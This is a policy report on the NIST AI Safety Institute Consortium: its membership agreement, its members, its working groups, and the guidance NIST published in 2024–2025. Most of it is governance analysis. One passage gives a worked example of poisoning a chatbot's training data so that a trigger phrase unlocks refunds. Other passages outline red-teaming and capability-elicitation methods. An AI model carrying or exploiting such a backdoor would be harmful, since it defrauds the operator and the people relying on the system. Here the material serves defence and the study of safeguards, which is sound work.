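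The clause also weakens the incentive to contribute, because any company can use a finished method whether or not it joined the consortium. Some members may therefore leave the work to others. Since the standard is "reasonable efforts", NIST has little basis for objecting to a member that attends meetings and does not do much else.

### Amendments and exit

Under clause 6.1, NIST can require every member to accept the same amendment and can terminate the membership of those that refuse. In an ordinary CRADA, a party that wants a change has to discuss it in good faith, and the change takes effect only when both sides have signed.

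NIST had a practical reason to depart from this. If each of 280 members could negotiate its own changes, NIST would soon have 280 different contracts, with different secrecy rules for people working on the same project. If a change needed everyone's consent, a single member could block it. A uniform amendment avoids both problems, but it leaves members no contractual way to defend the terms or purpose they signed up for. If the purpose changes, a member that joined to work on AI fairness can only accept the new one or leave.

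NIST could have required two-thirds of members to approve an amendment, which would have kept the contracts identical while giving members some say over large changes. Under the text it chose, members can put pressure on NIST over a change only by leaving in large numbers. NIST has used its power to amend the agreement, most visibly on 29 May 2026, when it announced that existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment.

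Clause 6.2 lets either side end a membership on 30 days' notice. A member can therefore leave if it dislikes the consortium's agenda or if a project starts to produce embarrassing results. The clause probably made the agreement easier for companies' lawyers to approve. NIST can also use it to drop a member without amending the agreement.

### What members can say in public

Clause 7.5 contains a short text that members can use to describe their participation. It describes the member as collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science for AI, and includes NIST's usual disclaimer about not evaluating or endorsing products. The University of Southern California used the text almost word for word on its website. MLCommons used much of it in its own announcement and kept the disclaimer about endorsement.

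The 2023 clause approved one text in advance but did not ban others. At the launch in February 2024, NIST published a page of members' statements in their own words. Adobe, for example, wrote that the consortium's mission "reflects and builds on" the company's commitments under its own AI ethics program. A reader could easily take this to mean that NIST had looked at Adobe's program and approved of it, an impression the standard text is meant to prevent. The 2026 amendment made the approved wording the only public statement members can make about the consortium, as NIST explains in its answers to members' questions.

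### What members do not have to do

None of these clauses obliges a member to test a model, change a product or follow a guideline. For example, an AI company might sign the agreement, pay its $1,000 and send an engineer to the meetings of a red-teaming group. It could then release a new model without telling NIST beforehand or letting anyone examine it. It could also ignore the group's guidance on red-teaming, even if its own engineer helped write it. If the engineer learned at a meeting how to get past the model's safeguards, the agreement would not require the company to fix the problem, but it would restrict what she could disclose about the group's results.

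The clauses on effort come closest to creating a duty to test. A company that had offered a model for the consortium's research and agreed on a project with it would have to make reasonable efforts to provide the model. But the company chooses whether to make the offer, and it can end its membership a month later. Clause 4.6 covers the results of any model tests but does not require anyone to run them. NIST also does not seem to have intended the consortium as a check on products. The 2023 notice describes assessing "test systems and prototypes" to inform NIST's later work on measurement.

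Biden's executive order did oblige some developers to report safety tests in 2024, but membership in the consortium made no difference to that duty.

NIST asked little of members, but the agreement had to suit everyone who signed it. University departments and civil rights groups have no models to submit for testing, and many companies would probably have refused to sign an agreement that required them to submit theirs. NIST has no power to compel them. More than 600 organizations sent letters of interest for a research partnership along these general lines, and it seems unlikely that nearly as many would have applied to a body that could delay their products.

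In principle, NIST could still add such a duty under clause 6.1 by sending all members an amendment that commits them to follow its guidelines. Members who refused would lose their membership, early access to results, and the right to say they are collaborating with NIST. They could keep using the published methods for free, so a company that found the guidelines expensive to follow would have little reason to sign.

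## Who joined, and how members were chosen

NIST estimates on its current application page that the form to join takes about five minutes, including reading the instructions. Getting through NIST's screening and signing the agreement are harder.

### Admission

To join, an organization first sends a letter of interest by web form, email or post. The letter must state the role the organization would play, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical resources it would use. The current form also asks for a project team and a principal investigator, who would be NIST's main contact for research. An applicant that has not yet chosen a team can type "UNKNOWN".

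NIST then screens and verifies each applicant under internal procedures that it does not describe. It selects members from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It is hard to tell how much judgment this involves. If NIST checked only that a letter was complete, it would have to admit early applicants with little to offer. If it also weighs what applicants offer, the order of arrival matters less than it would under a strict first-come, first-served rule.

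The first round drew more than 600 letters in 75 days, and NIST named just over 220 organizations at the launch in February 2024. It later admitted more of these applicants and notified those it declined. There is no public list of unsuccessful applicants, so outsiders cannot check whether small groups or critics of the industry fared worse than large companies. The first-come rule probably favors organizations that monitor the Federal Register. Since May 2026 there has been no deadline, and NIST expects to review new letters about twice a year.

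A selected organization then signs the consortium's CRADA. The signatory must have the legal authority to bind the organization, which a principal investigator may not have. The agreement must name everyone who takes part, even people who help only informally or briefly. Adding a colleague requires an amendment, and the new person cannot take part until NIST returns the signed copy.

Individuals cannot join on their own, because NIST admits only legal entities. An independent researcher or an informal network of volunteers has to find a member organization that will put them on its team. NIST's 2023 working group on generative AI, by contrast, was open to anyone.

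NIST encourages foreign organizations to apply, subject to the same screening. Citadel AI, a Japanese startup that makes tools for testing AI systems, was on the launch list, and the University of Genova is on the current one. NIST does not say which members it admitted under the separate agreement for bodies that cannot sign CRADAs. The most likely one at launch was the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, a federal agency.

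### Who was on the launch list

NIST published an alphabetical list of 225 entries in February 2024, five of them marked provisional. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence, the University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo each appeared twice, so the list named 222 institutions. NIST also keeps a current list, last updated on 20 October 2026, which shows how many of them remain.

| Type of member | February 2024 | Still listed in October 2026 |
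|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 10 | 9 |
| Other companies | 109 | 56 |
| Universities and colleges | 36 | 28 |
| Civil society, labor and research nonprofits | 46 | 23 |
| Trade and professional associations | 18 | 15 |
| State governments | 2 | 1 |
| Federal agencies | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 222 | 132 |

Some of the sorting required judgment. The ten developers are companies prominent in early 2024 for offering their own general-purpose AI models: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Nvidia, Databricks and Salesforce also train models but count as other companies because they are better known for chips or business software. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and EleutherAI train models too but count as nonprofits. A looser rule would raise the number of developers to about 15. University research centers count as universities,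 and two health systems, Cleveland Clinic and Kaiser Permanente, count as companies.

Companies made up a little over half of the launch list, and most of them do not build AI models. They include banks, consultancies, law firms, defense contractors, an oil company and a seed company. According to VentureBeat, NIST called the consortium "the largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date". That description fits members such as MLCommons and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, but is less apt for the National Retail Federation.

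Large companies could participate both directly and through trade groups. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were members, and so was their association, the Frontier Model Forum. Three other trade groups for software and technology companies were also members.

Some of the nonprofits, such as RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, are large research organizations that do much of their work for the government. About eight work mainly on the risks of advanced AI. Others represent people whom AI systems might harm, including the National Fair Housing Alliance and UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the only labor organization, was a provisional member.

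NIST said the consortium included state and local governments, but the only ones on the launch list were California and Kansas state agencies. No city or county was listed under its own name.

The most notable absence was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had released its first chatbot three months earlier. The French developer Mistral and the leading Chinese developers were also missing. An organization could be missing because it did not apply, NIST declined it, or its paperwork was unfinished. The current list includes xAI, under the name SpaceXAI, but not Mistral or the leading Chinese developers.

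### How many members there are

NIST reported more than 200 members at the consortium's launch. By its first in-person meeting, in December 2024, the consortium had more than 290, as well as some state and local governments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. When NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, it reported more than 280.

Both later figures, including the slightly higher one for 2024, come from NIST, which has not explained the difference. A few members may have left or merged, or NIST may have counted differently. The consortium was closed to new applicants in December 2024 and was expected to reopen in 2025, but it did not call for new members until May 2026.

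The current list is much shorter, with 190 entries, or about 187 institutions without repeats. About 90 of the organizations on the launch list no longer appear, including Hugging Face, Stanford, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Data & Society Research Institute. NIST gives no reason. One possible explanation is that existing members had to sign an amendment to stay, and NIST now lists only those that have signed. In that case, some of the missing members may just be slow to sign. The figure of 280 is therefore best read as the membership before the amendment, and 187 as the number of institutions NIST listed in October 2026.

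About 55 institutions on the current list were not on the launch list, including Oracle, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Public records do not show which organizations were the first admitted under the 2026 call, because NIST does not publish joining dates and the consortium had already grown by about that many members during 2024. The University of Illinois, for example, was missing from the launch list, although Newswise reported that it joined as a provisional member on launch day. Even the name SpaceXAI does not show when that company joined, because members can have NIST update their names.

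### What members said they would contribute

NIST has not published the letters of interest, which are the best evidence of what applicants offered. Around the time of the launch, it published about 125 statements from members, most of them general expressions of support. Google, for instance, was excited to "share our expertise", and Meta was enthusiastic about working closely with the institute. NIST posted no statements from Anthropic, Cohere or OpenAI. Nvidia announced its membership separately, and the part of its announcement that The Fast Mode, a trade publication, reported was equally general.

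Smaller organizations made most of the specific offers:

- Civic Hacker, a small software company, said it was contributing staff, software, prototypes and memos.
- Kitware, which develops open-source software, planned to contribute its tools for designing, explaining and testing AI systems.
- Citadel AI offered its technology and pointed to LangCheck, its open-source toolkit for evaluating applications built on language models in several languages.
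- MLCommons pointed to its AI safety benchmarks and the testing platform for them.
- OpenPolicy, which represents a coalition of smaller AI companies, promised research, benchmarks and tools.
- Taraaz, a human rights nonprofit, offered expertise in adversarial testing, in evaluating AI in several languages, and in assessing effects on human rights.
- The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and advocacy groups, offered its existing guidance on releasing AI models and on synthetic media.

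These offers were mainly of expertise or existing tools and documents. A few larger members were somewhat specific. Adobe offered lessons from its work on labeling the origin of digital content, IBM mentioned its AI technology, and Intel mentioned "technical expertise and resources". No member publicly pledged a stated amount of computing time, a named dataset or a particular model for testing, although NIST had asked for models, data and infrastructure in its 2023 notice.

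Members may have offered more than their statements show, since the statements were publicity and a company could have offered a model privately in its letter. But the public cannot compare what members promised with what they later did. Members must now use NIST's approved wording and send articles for outside publication, such as op-eds, to NIST for clearance, so it will also be harder to learn about future contributions from them.

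### What such a mixed group can agree on

Members had different ideas of what the consortium was for. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, wanted to know whether the most advanced systems were safe enough. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, mentioned only misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Data & Society Research Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, wanted standards that protect people's rights, while the database company MongoDB wanted ways to test AI systems "without stifling innovation". These aims are compatible, but members pursuing them compete for time in the same meetings and with the same NIST staff.

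Suppose a working group drafts a method for measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. A bank, a model developer and a fair housing group could probably agree that testers should publish the number of questions, the prompts and the marking rule. Agreeing on a pass mark would be much harder. A developer whose model fails 2 percent of the time has an obvious reason to oppose a 1 percent limit. The fair housing group might care more about software that wrongly rejects tenants, and want the working group to measure that first.

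A body like this is therefore better suited to developing shared vocabulary, templates for describing AI systems, and rules for reporting tests than to setting limits on acceptable risk. The agreement lets NIST overrule members, but NIST needs companies to adopt its methods voluntarily, so it has good reason to avoid a limit that most of them would ignore.

### What it costs a small member

Membership mainly takes staff time, which is a much larger burden for a nonprofit with five employees than for a company with a safety team of 50. If each sends someone to all five working groups for four hours a month per group, the nonprofit spends 20 of its roughly 800 monthly working hours, or 2.5 percent. The company's team spends 0.25 percent. Both can probably spare the time to attend meetings.

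The gap matters more when a group has to build something. If a new test needs one full-time person for three months, the nonprofit gives up a fifth of its staff for that period and the company's safety team gives up 2 percent. Small members are therefore more likely to comment on drafts than to write them. The rule on named participants also puts them at a disadvantage. If a nonprofit's only named participant resigns, her replacement cannot take part until NIST processes an amendment, whereas a large company can have several people named already.

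The burden is lighter for nonprofits such as METR, whose ordinary work is testing AI models, than for a civil rights group or a library. A CRADA does not allow NIST to pay members, and NIST could not have paid them much anyway. Rumman Chowdhury, who led machine learning ethics at Twitter and later co-founded Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat that the new AI Safety Institute was "an unfunded mandate". Senators from both parties had asked for $10 million to set it up, but it was unclear at the launch whether they would get it.

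Half of the nonprofits on the launch list are missing from the current one, and so are almost half of the companies outside the developer group. Those companies include Accenture, Bank of America and Visa, which could easily have paid the fee and spared the staff, so these costs may not be why the nonprofits are missing.

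## How the five working groups were set up and run

NIST divided the consortium's first work among five working groups. *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that NIST based the groups on a workshop it hosted on 17 November 2023. Organizations were still sending letters of interest then, so future members may have influenced how NIST split up the work. They had much less influence on its content, because NIST took most of the groups' instructions almost word for word from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2024) said the groups would "sustain, scale, and implement" elements of the order.

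### The five mandates

| Working group | What it was to deliver | Section of the order | Order's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | A companion to the AI RMF, minimum guidance for federal agencies, and ways to put the AI RMF into practice | 4.1(a)(i)(A) for the companion | 26 July 2024 |
| Synthetic content | A survey of ways to trace, label and detect AI-made content | 4.5(a) | 26 June 2024 |
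| Capability evaluations | Guidance and benchmarks for testing harmful capabilities, and places to run the tests | 4.1(a)(i)(C) and 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | 26 July 2024 |
| Red-teaming | Guidelines that help developers run red-team tests | 4.1(a)(ii) | 26 July 2024 |
| Safety and security | Guidelines for managing the risks of the most capable general-purpose models | 4.1(a)(ii)(A) | 26 July 2024 |

The deadlines applied to the Secretary of Commerce, not to the consortium's members. When Raimondo announced it on 8 February 2024, 101 of the 270 days had passed.

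The first group's most familiar task was the companion to the AI RMF, which the 2,500 volunteers in NIST's public working group on generative AI were already helping with. Its second task, guidance for federal agencies, matched a different part of the executive order, on the government's own use of AI. Its third, putting the AI RMF into practice, was a goal NIST had set for the whole consortium.

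Synthetic content means text, images, audio or video that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. The second group's mandate covered six subjects, including watermarking (embedding hard-to-remove information that shows where content came from) and preventing AI systems from producing sexual images of children. The order called for a report on existing methods and on what could still be developed, so the group did not have to develop a detector itself. The report would lead to Commerce Department guidance, and then to White House instructions on how agencies should label their own content (Federal Register, 2023).

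Capability evaluations were harder because no mature method existed. The order required NIST only to launch an initiative on guidance and benchmarks, not to finish them, and named cybersecurity and biosecurity as example areas. It also gave the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, 270 days to plan its own tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The department had more experience with the subject than the working group did, and better access to classified information.

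The red-teaming group's subject had the most direct legal consequences, because the order required some developers to report test results and NIST's guidance would govern those results. Until NIST wrote the guidance, these developers had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself. Several of the companies likely to face this requirement were consortium members, so they could help shape the guidance for their own reports. They knew more about such tests than almost anyone, but they also had an interest in guidance that was easy to satisfy. The guidance did not have to cover AI used as a component of national security systems.

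The fifth group dealt with what the order calls dual-use foundation models, which are broadly applicable models that perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities. The order includes guidelines for managing these models in its instruction on red-teaming, but NIST gave them a separate group. It moved another part of that instruction, on test environments, to the capability evaluations group. The divisions between the last three groups were therefore a little arbitrary, and a developer with one safety team might have wanted to send the same people to all three.

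NIST left some of the order's tasks out of the five mandates, including work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and a companion to its guidance on secure software, which it still published in draft in April 2024. The mandates also omitted the three tasks in the 2023 notice that had no obvious counterpart in the order. An organization that had applied mainly to work on one of these, such as workforce skills, would have had to join a group on another subject.

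### How a group worked

NIST assigned members to groups and had the final say. The staff who worked with them came from its AI Safety Institute and AI Innovation Lab. A separate official, the consortium manager, handles changes to the list of people each member has named.

Members did not meet in person as a consortium until December 2024, so the groups presumably did most of their work in video calls and shared documents. NIST has not published the names of the groups' leaders, their meeting dates, or their membership lists.

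Members' announcements add only a little detail. University of Maryland's *UMD Joins National Consortium Dedicated to Improving AI Trustworthiness and Safety* names two units that would lead its work, an institute on trustworthy AI in law and society and a laboratory for intelligence and security research. SoS-VO's *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* describes the University at Albany's plan to contribute through its red-teaming center, part of a college of emergency preparedness and cybersecurity. Both announcements describe plans, so they are weak evidence of what people later did in the groups.

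Borhane Blili-Hamelin, a consultant at the AI auditing firm BABL AI who took part in the consortium, said it gave outside organizations "a persistent space" to work together on evaluation and safety (Werner, 2024, *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute*). That suggests the work continued beyond one or two large meetings. But BABL AI published the remark to promote its own participation, and the remark included no examples of what the groups had made.

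### From a member's comment to a NIST text

The groups had little time to write first drafts. NIST's public request for information, issued in December 2023, closed in February 2024, the month the consortium launched. In April, less than three months after the groups became public, NIST released drafts on generative AI risks, secure software, synthetic content and international work on standards. Unless the groups had done a lot of work in that time, their main chance to influence these documents was to respond to the drafts before July.

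Members could also comment on NIST's drafts outside the consortium. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, has called itself "a proud member" of the consortium. On 2 June 2024 it emailed comments on the April drafts to NIST's public docket, as any organization could. SIIA (2024) focused on the generative AI profile, which was the first working group's subject, and on the plan for international standards. SIIA may have wanted its position on the record, or it may have doubted that a remark in a meeting would be enough. One letter is not enough to tell which, but it shows that membership did not replace the ordinary way of lobbying NIST.

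Suggestions made in comment letters are easier to trace than those made in working groups. If a hospital's engineer persuaded the red-teaming group that testers should report failed attacks as well as successful ones, and NIST added a sentence about it, a reader of the finished guidance could not trace the sentence to her. If the hospital made the same point in a comment letter, a reader could compare the letter with the draft and the final text.

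### The December 2024 plenary

The consortium held its first in-person meeting at the University of Maryland in December 2024. NIST dates it 7 December and Werner 3 December. Werner is probably right, since 7 December was a Saturday and he published his account on 9 December, three days before NIST created its page. According to Werner, the meeting was for members only, and people could attend remotely. He writes that 280 organizations were represented, but that may be the consortium's total membership rather than the number that attended.

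NIST's summary mentions three presentations by members:

- One covered a voluntary reporting template, a form on which organizations could share how they manage the risks in NIST's generative AI profile.
- Another dealt with ways to evaluate whether general-purpose models could help people misuse chemistry or biology.
- The third assessed safeguards against the misuse of models that developers offer as a service.

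NIST did not say which groups prepared these three items, but by subject they seem to belong to the groups on generative AI risk management, capability evaluations, and safety and security. The summary has no separate item for red-teaming or synthetic content, but it gives the three only as examples, so those groups may have presented too.

The reporting template could have been useful because the profile recommends actions but does not give companies a common way to report whether they took them. If two chatbot vendors completed the same form, a buyer could see that one had tested its product with outside experts and the other had not. The buyer would still have to trust the answers, because nobody would check them.

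The work on safeguards had a narrower scope than its title suggests. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and update the protections. It loses most of that control once it publishes the model's weights, and Biden's order had warned that users could then remove the safeguards. The order assigned the question of published weights to a different part of the Commerce Department.

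NIST named the topics of the presentations but did not publish their findings. According to its headline, the meeting would outline research priorities for 2025, but the only plan in the text is to reopen applications. Werner's article does not list any priorities for 2025 either. Blili-Hamelin came away "hopeful" but acknowledged that agreeing on effective practices for general-purpose AI was complex.

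### The first chemical and biological security group

In May 2026 NIST announced that it was restarting the Chemical and Biological Security Task Group "from the consortium's previous incarnation". This is the clearest evidence that the task group existed, and its name suggests that the original consortium had smaller units inside or alongside its five working groups. The task group was most likely part of the capability evaluations working group, because that group's mandate covered biosecurity.

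The group may well have prepared the chemical and biological presentation at the plenary, whose three parts were threat modeling, capability assessment and evaluation methodology. Threat modeling means working out who might misuse a model and how, since a trained team and a lone beginner need different kinds of help. Capability assessment means determining whether the model can provide that help, and evaluation methodology is how to test this reliably. The order matters because a written exam is a poor test of danger if a beginner's real obstacle is laboratory technique. NIST did not publish the takeaways, so it is unclear whether members had agreed on a method or only on a list of problems.

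Two months before the plenary, the AI Safety Institute asked the public for information on developing and using chemical and biological AI models responsibly (NIST, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, 2024). These are mainly specialized tools, such as software that designs proteins, whereas the plenary presentation was about general-purpose models. Anyone could respond, including people outside the consortium.

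The details of such tests could help attackers, which is a good reason to keep them private. But NIST could have published the group's membership, meeting dates and a general account of its conclusions without much risk.

NIST has not said when the first group stopped. In its July 2026 answers to members' questions, NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which implies that much of the other work had also stopped or slowed.

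### What is missing from the public record

When NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, FedScoop reported that it had been unclear from the start what the body was doing, and that NIST had shared no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The second claim is slightly too sweeping, since NIST had published the five groups' mandates and a summary of the plenary. However, the mandates show only what NIST wanted from the groups, and the summary is about a page long.

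The remaining evidence depends heavily on members' own accounts. Werner's article appears to be the only public account of a consortium meeting by a member, and it is the only source for the meeting's format and more plausible date. Only the universities' own announcements show which departments planned to take part. Members had good reasons to sound enthusiastic, and the agreement barred them from disclosing research results before NIST did, so the lack of complaints in these accounts is not good evidence that the groups worked well.

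The missing records also make it hard to explain the groups' low profile. The groups may have done little, or they may have given NIST useful advice that it absorbed into its own documents. Attendance lists and agendas would help show which, and they should contain few trade secrets. Outsiders could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, though a keyword search like the one Alliance Defending Freedom requested is a poor way to find out how often a group met.

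## What was published in 2024 and 2025, and how much came from the consortium

Any useful advice the working groups gave NIST should show up in the guidelines it published while they were running. NIST said on its consortium page that it had brought the members together to develop "science-based and empirically backed guidelines and standards". It published four relevant documents in this period: a profile of the AI RMF for generative AI (AI 600-1), a report on synthetic content (AI 100-4), guidelines on the misuse of powerful models (AI 800-1), and a guide to developing AI models securely (SP 800-218A). None of them was published under the consortium's name.

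NIST posted drafts of three of them on 29 April 2024. On 26 July, the deadline in Biden's order for much of this work, it finished two and released a first draft of the misuse guidelines, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The same day it released Dioptra, a free program for testing how well AI software withstands attacks.

| Document | First draft | Latest version | Status |
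|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1, generative AI profile | 29 April 2024 | 26 July 2024 | Final |
| SP 800-218A, secure development | 29 April 2024 | 26 July 2024 | Final |
| AI 100-4, synthetic content | 29 April 2024 | 20 November 2024 | Final |
| AI 800-1, misuse risk | 26 July 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Second draft |

NIST does not seem to have withdrawn any of them. Its main page on the AI RMF, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still lists the generative AI profile, and in April 2026 NIST added a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. But NIST is revising the framework itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Three of the generative AI profile's 12 risks (harmful bias, information integrity and environmental impacts) cover similar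 topics, so NIST may have to revise the profile as well.

The misuse guidelines are apparently still a draft. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the consultation on the second version as closed. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describing the guide as an active initiative as of August 2025.

### The generative AI profile

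The AI RMF divides each of its four functions into numbered subcategories. Under some of these subcategories, the profile suggests actions for organizations that build or use generative AI. Each action has a code, such as GV-1.3-003 for the third suggested action under subcategory 1.3 of the "govern" function. A label next to each action shows which risks it addresses, and each table lists the kinds of staff who might carry out the actions.

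NIST chose 12 risks:

- easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- confabulation, where a system presents false content with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, and outputs that become too uniform
- poor interaction between people and AI, such as trusting a system too much or becoming attached to it
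- false or misleading information spreading more easily
- weaker information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- components from suppliers that nobody has checked properly

NIST included only risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The list therefore omits models that evade human control, although Biden's order had named that as one way a model could be dangerous. The choice is defensible for a guide that a bank or hospital might use, but it makes the profile less useful to the few companies building the most capable models.

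The first risk in NIST's generative AI profile is easier access to harmful information or design capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Studies available in mid-2024 had found that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. Making a weapon also takes expertise, materials and equipment. NIST concluded that the danger depends on which barriers stop an attacker and whether AI helps overcome them. It added that specialized tools for designing molecules might eventually help more than chatbots.

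NIST links this risk to at least 13 actions under "govern" alone. Before developing a highly capable model, a company should write a plan for testing it periodically for CBRN and hacking capabilities, and decide how it would respond to the results (GV-1.3-003). It should set minimum thresholds that a system must meet before release (GV-1.3-002) and plan how to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable (GV-1.3-007). If a system may raise national security risks, the company should involve national security professionals (GV-2.1-004). It should also protect employees who report serious dangers to public safety on reasonable grounds (GV-2.1-005).

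These are sensible steps, but NIST leaves the hard decisions to each company. One developer might refuse to release a model that answers more than 20 percent of restricted laboratory questions correctly. Another might release any model unless it at least doubles a beginner's chance of completing a laboratory task. Both could claim to have followed GV-1.3-002, even if the same model passed one test and failed the other. NIST intended this flexibility, since the AI RMF lets each organization set its own tolerance for risk. As a result, two companies using the profile may not be equally safe.

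### The secure development profile

SP 800-218A is a companion to NIST's February 2022 Secure Software Development Framework, as Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* explains. The framework has four groups of practices: preparing the organization, protecting the software, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. The companion keeps these groups and adds advice for people who develop AI models or build them into products.

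The most important additions concern model weights and training data, which ordinary software does not have. NIST advises developers to protect both from theft and tampering, as they would protect source code. It also adds a practice of checking data before use for signs of tampering or poisoning (malicious examples planted by an attacker), recording where the data came from, and noting any data of unknown origin.

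Suppose a retailer trains a customer service chatbot on 50,000 of its own past conversations and 2,000 bought from a supplier. Someone at the supplier has planted 100 conversations in which a customer uses an odd phrase and immediately gets a refund. The chatbot may learn to give a refund to anyone who uses that phrase. The retailer's programmers wouldn't find the problem by reviewing the code, because it is in the training data. If they had followed NIST's advice, they would have recorded the supplier's conversations as a separate source and searched them for unusual patterns, which would give them a reasonable chance of noticing the phrase. If they became suspicious later, they could also remove that source and retrain the chatbot.

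This guide is closer to established practice than the other three documents are. Programmers already knew how to restrict access to files and keep records of what goes into a product, so NIST mainly had to extend those methods to data and model weights.

### The report on synthetic content

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) surveys techniques and has no numbered actions for developers to follow. The AI Safety Institute announced it on 20 November 2024 as its first guidance on synthetic content, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*. Biden's order had required the underlying report to reach the White House by 26 June. The Commerce Department may have delivered an earlier version privately, so the public date does not prove that the report was late.

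NIST divides the techniques into two kinds. Provenance tracking records where content came from and how it has changed. It can use a watermark inside the image, sound or text, or metadata, which is information attached to a file. Synthetic content detection checks whether AI produced an item, and can look for a watermark, metadata or other traces that AI tools leave.

For example, the maker of an image generator could put an invisible watermark in every picture and attach metadata with a cryptographic signature, which lets a recipient check that nobody has altered the metadata. If a social network strips out the metadata when a user posts a picture, the network can still find the watermark if it has the right detector. NIST suggests combining the two methods for this reason. Neither helps much when someone gives a genuine photograph a false caption. A label confirming that the photograph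 is authentic might even make the caption more believable, and NIST warns that transparency can create a false sense of trust.

Detection without a watermark is harder to use at scale. On a website with 10,000 images, 200 of them synthetic, a detector that catches 95 percent of synthetic images and wrongly flags 5 percent of real ones would correctly flag 190 images and wrongly flag 490. Only 28 percent of the flagged images would be synthetic. An analyst who examines each flagged image could still find this useful, but automatic labels for the public would mostly be wrong. NIST similarly suggests that such detectors may suit analysts at social networks or specialized nonprofits better than a general audience.

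The report also covers sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Developers can remove such material from training data, block requests for it, and filter a model's output. They can also compare images with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already confirmed as illegal. A newly generated image has no hash on record, so developers need the other filters too.

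NIST wrote that researchers had not fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. It mostly left out education, regulation and market incentives, though it acknowledged that technical methods may need them to succeed.

### The drafts on misuse

The AI Safety Institute published the first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump returned to office. These guidelines are the most demanding of the four documents for companies that develop the most capable models. They cover only deliberate misuse, not accidents, and they exclude smaller specialized models.

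The second draft has seven objectives: identify potential misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor what happens afterwards, and disclose how the company manages the risk. Under these, NIST lists 20 practices, each with recommendations and examples of documents that would show whether a company had carried it out.

The process starts before training, when the developer estimates what the new model will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use, which NIST calls proxy models. The developer then writes threat profiles, each covering who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and the harm that could follow.

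A developer should then estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. Suppose a criminal who wants to extort money from a hospital has to find a weakness in its network, write a program that exploits it, get in unnoticed, and persuade the hospital to pay. If the chances of success at these steps are 50, 20, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded, the overall chance is 2 percent. If existing hacking tools raise the chance of writing a working program from 20 to 40 percent, the overall chance is 4 percent. If the new model raises it to 60 percent, the overall chance is 6 percent. The model's marginal risk is therefore 2 percentage points, because the criminal could already reach 4 percent without it.

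This way of counting seems right for deciding whether to release one model, but it works less well when many companies use it, because each developer can treat the previous developer's model as an existing tool. Five releases in a row might each help an attacker only slightly but together make the attack much easier. NIST partly addresses this by telling developers to update their estimates when conditions outside the company change, but the draft's baseline still includes existing AI models.

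To measure the risk, developers can begin with quick automated tests. If these clearly show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer may be able to stop there. Otherwise it should move to slower, more realistic tests. Testers should try to get the best possible performance from the model by adjusting prompts, connecting it to other software or training it further, because an attacker might do the same. When interpreting the results, the developer should allow for attackers who could put in more effort than the testers did.

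A red team cannot break into a real hospital, so NIST says it should be given a substitute task that is at least as easy as the real crime. If the team fails at an easier task, criminals will probably fail at the real one, but failure at a harder task shows very little. A team with two weeks may also need extra help, such as greater access to the model, to make up for the months that criminals could spend. NIST recommends choosing people who are independent of the developer and have no reason to want the test to fail.

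The developer then judges the risk that remains after its safeguards. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, since attackers will keep learning after release. If the developer cannot manage the risk adequately, it should consider changing or delaying the release. NIST makes a stronger recommendation for models that are safe only as long as outsiders cannot get hold of them. Developers should build such a model only once they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt further development if that risk rises.

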